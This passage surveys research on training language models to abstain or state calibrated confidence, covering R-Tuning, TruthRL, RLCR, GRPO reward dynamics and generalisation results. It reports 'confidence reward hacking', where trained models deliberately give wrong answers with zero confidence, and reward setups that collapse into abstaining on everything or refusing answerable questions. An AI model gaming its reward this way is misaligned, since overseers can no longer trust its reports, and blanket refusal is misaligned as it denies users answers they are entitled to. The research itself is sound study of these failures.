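R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to express doubt about the questions it tends to get wrong. The developers first have the model answer the training questions. When an answer is right, they add a statement to that example that the model is sure, and when it is wrong, a statement that it is unsure. They then fine-tune the model on these examples. Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment showed the importance of placing the doubt on unfamiliar questions rather than random ones.

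The label is crude, because a question that the model gets right six times in ten could end up in either group. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained this way have trouble abstaining in new domains, and that later fine-tuning can weaken their ability to abstain.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had learned to refuse in response to the instruction rather than to the missing answer. The researchers recommend putting the instruction in every prompt.

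### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can teach abstention without labels that mark which questions are too hard. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In the earlier example of eight attempts at a question, with three abstentions, four wrong answers and one lucky guess, the average reward is −0.375. Each abstention is therefore 0.375 above the average, and each wrong answer is 0.625 below it. Under a right-or-wrong reward, both were equally far below the average.

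If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses one, and declining to answer scores zero, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The user can't change that threshold, or tell whether an answer is just above it or nearly certain.

This reward can also teach a model to abstain on everything. *KARL* (2026) traces the problem to groups of attempts that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If seven attempts are wrong and one is "I don't know", the abstention gets +2.6 and each wrong answer gets −0.4 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, however small the penalty for errors is. A model gets many such groups early in training, when it still fails at questions it could learn to answer. Once all its attempts are abstentions, every reward is the same and learning stops.

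*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in a maze where a program could head for the goal or for a safe square that was much easier to reach. The goal earned a reward of 1 and the safe square earned 0.4. Within a few updates, the program went to the safe square every time, both with GRPO and RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With RLOO, lowering the safe square's reward to 0.1 made the program stop going there, and only a reward near 0.2 kept some of both behaviors. The paper proves that when one outcome has nearly all the probability, the training signal that could move the model away from it shrinks toward zero.

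Their remedy is to maximize

(1 − *c*) ln P(success) + *c* ln (1 − P(error))

where *c* is the value of abstaining, between 0 and 1. Logarithms keep the pressure on when success is rare. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds as much to the first term as raising it from 40% to 80%.

On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model with the ordinary reward always answered, the cautious one abstained on about 73% of the problems, and nearly all its abstentions replaced wrong answers.

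### A reward for accurate confidence

Abstaining gives the user one bit of information, whereas a stated probability lets each user choose a threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Mehul Damani, Isha Puri and colleagues, introduces reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, assesses it and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score:

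- 1 − (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right
- −*c*² if the answer is wrong

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, while stating 0.95 scores about 0.24. Better answers also score higher under the formula. An answer with a 0.3 chance of being right can score at most 0.09 on average.

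The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model couldn't always find the answer. Training with a right-or-wrong reward gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37. RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On mathematics problems, accuracy was again almost equal (72.9% and 72.7%), and RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

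Part of the gain comes from having the model write out an assessment of its answer, which raised the average response length on HotpotQA from 113 tokens to 249. The trained model's calibration error was 0.09 when it was told to skip the assessment. Adding the assessment to a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so changing the reward mattered far more.

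A user who gets one answer with a confidence of 0.4 still doesn't know what the alternatives are. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis at 0.30 each. On a set of medical cases, the correct diagnosis was among the new model's three answers 77% of the time, compared with 65% for three attempts by the single-answer model. However, the new model's first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer.

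### When wrong answers pay better

RLCR's reward needs its right-answer part because, under the Brier term alone, a model can score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right that reports 0.6 gets an average reward of −0.24, but it gets 0 if it deliberately answers wrong and states zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards rule it out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

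Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues set three requirements:

- Higher confidence must raise *f* and lower *g*.
- Stating the true chance of being right must give the best average reward.
- The average reward for an accurate statement must increase with the chance of being right, so that the model does best by giving its best answer.

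They prove that a weak version of these requirements, which allows ties, holds exactly when

*f* ′(*c*) / (*c* − 1) = *g* ′(*c*) / *c* ≤ 0 for every *c*

and *f* is at least as large as *g* as confidence approaches zero. In other words, a right answer given with no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer given with no confidence. If the Brier term has weight *k*, then *f*(0) = 1 − *k* and *g*(0) = 0, so the weight can be at most 1. RLCR uses exactly 1. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score fails the test, because ln *c* goes to minus infinity as *c* approaches zero.

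The left half of the table gives the average of each reward for a model that states its true chance of being right. A negative average is worse than the 0 the model could get by answering wrong on purpose. The right half gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on HotpotQA questions with some passages missing, after Tan and colleagues trained it with each reward.

| Reward | Average at a 0.6 chance | Average at a 0.4 chance | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
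|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 0.36 | 0.16 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 0.12 | −0.08 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answer plus logarithmic score | −0.07 | −0.27 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term alone | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier term doubled, a model earns a higher expected reward by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 only when its chance of being right is below 50%. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy with the same reward fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, while RLCR's accuracy stayed at about 51% on the easy problems. Models that had stopped attempting the problems sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence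 of 0.

### Averaging over penalties

Kalai and colleagues proposed penalizing wrong answers on tests so that a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train this directly. They put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and penalized wrong answers accordingly. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

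Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence instead, and averaged its reward over all possible thresholds. As with test scores, the average depends on the Brier score, and on their scale it equals RLCR's reward. Giving more weight to very low and very high thresholds produces a logarithmic reward, with limits to keep it finite.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and measured how much its ratio of right to wrong answers improved when it could abstain, averaged over thresholds for abstaining. On BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics test, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for the trained model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, abstaining made the ratio about 2.2 times as high for the trained model and 1.2 times as high for GPT-5. This compares how well the models recognize their errors, not their mathematical ability.

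He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, later showed that thresholds in the prompt can work. They attribute the earlier failures to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets +2.6 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, so changing the penalty doesn't change the training signal. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which would otherwise dominate training.

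The resulting 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the prompt set a target of 10% accuracy on the questions it answered, and on 49% when the target was 90%. Its accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. Models trained with TruthRL's fixed penalty hardly changed their behavior when the target changed.

### Does calibration carry over to new datasets?

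The trained models are weakest on questions unlike those in training, where a confidence estimate is most useful. The table shows calibration error before and after training, on the training dataset and averaged over four to six others. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and gives a probability to each possible confidence from 0 to 100, and the loss is the average Brier score, weighted by those probabilities.

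| Method and model | Trained on | Training dataset, before → after | Other datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B | HotpotQA | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen 2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| RLCR, Qwen 2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| RLCR, Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 |

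Calibration improved on new datasets in every row, so the models learned something general. But for the models that were well calibrated after training, calibration error was two to seven times as large on new datasets as on the training dataset. The improvement also varied by dataset, which the averages don't show. With ConfTuner, Llama's error fell from 0.19 to 0.04 on trivia, but only from 0.15 to 0.14 on questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning.

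Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new kinds of questions is often still high. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR did better on such questions than a right-or-wrong reward, which raised the error from 0.40 to 0.46. RLCR's accuracy on the new datasets was 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for the right-or-wrong reward. In training on mathematics, adding a short stage of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR cut the error on other datasets further, to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

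*CALIBER* (2026) points out that a low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On the new datasets, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.68, and the one trained on mathematics had 0.60. Both are better than the base model's 0.54 and 0.53, but a user who relied on the models' confidence would still often trust a wrong answer over a right one.

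Training a separate model to judge confidence may help. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a companion model on the main model's attempts without changing the main model's training. After training on mathematics, the companion had a calibration error of 0.104 on factual questions, compared with 0.354 for RLCR. Wu and colleagues' mathematics-trained model had a calibration error similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

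Other evidence suggests that the internal signals themselves don't generalize widely. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one domain and tested them on another. The probes worked across datasets that needed similar reasoning, but not reliably across factual recall, logic and mathematics. If there is no single internal sign of being wrong, training on one kind of question can connect a model's stated confidence only to the signs that matter for those questions.

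Confidence training can also extend beyond question answering. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to predict during a task whether they would succeed. The AUROC of their stated confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68, from 0.58 to 0.72, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in three environments. Before training, the uncertainty of the agents' next-token probabilities predicted success better than their stated confidence did in all three.

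### Confidence that ignores the question

Training with a proper scoring rule can still leave a model's confidence only weakly related to the difficulty of the question. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, which uses such a rule. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

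They trace this to the confidence levels that models state before training. Three reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning strengthens only outputs the model already produces, so a model that almost never states 0.2 almost never receives the better reward that 0.2 would earn on a hard question. Wang and colleagues prove that the pressure toward any number is at most proportional to how often the model already states it. During RLCR training, the calibration error fell but the AUROC did not rise, because the model shifted its confidence between a few high values to match its average accuracy.

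*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that attributes part of models' overconfidence to confidence estimates that don't take into account the answer the model has just given.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the model by imitation before reinforcement learning. They collect 50 of the model's own answers to each question. Each answer gets a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average confidence matches the success rate of 0.6. The training set contains equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, so the model learns to state low confidence too. It learns only the confidence from wrong answers, not the reasoning. Adding this stage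 improved calibration and the ranking of answers for five reinforcement learning methods, with about the same accuracy.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

A model that abstains more will also withhold some right answers. By a rough estimate from He and colleagues' average results, raising the requested accuracy from 10% to 90% cut right answers from about 55 to 41 in every 100 questions, and wrong answers from about 26 to 10. The model lost nearly one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. That is worthwhile if an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, as a 90% threshold implies, but not if the user can easily check the answer.

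Some of these refusals are avoidable even at the chosen threshold. *CalibraRL* (2026) took questions to which a model that answers from retrieved documents sometimes replied "I don't know", and measured how often the model's other attempts at them were right. Many of the questions were hard for the model, but it was right more than half the time on some and almost always on a few. A fixed reward for abstaining ignores these differences, so *CalibraRL* adjusts the reward to the model's success rate on each question. Abstaining then earns less when the model usually gets the answer right.
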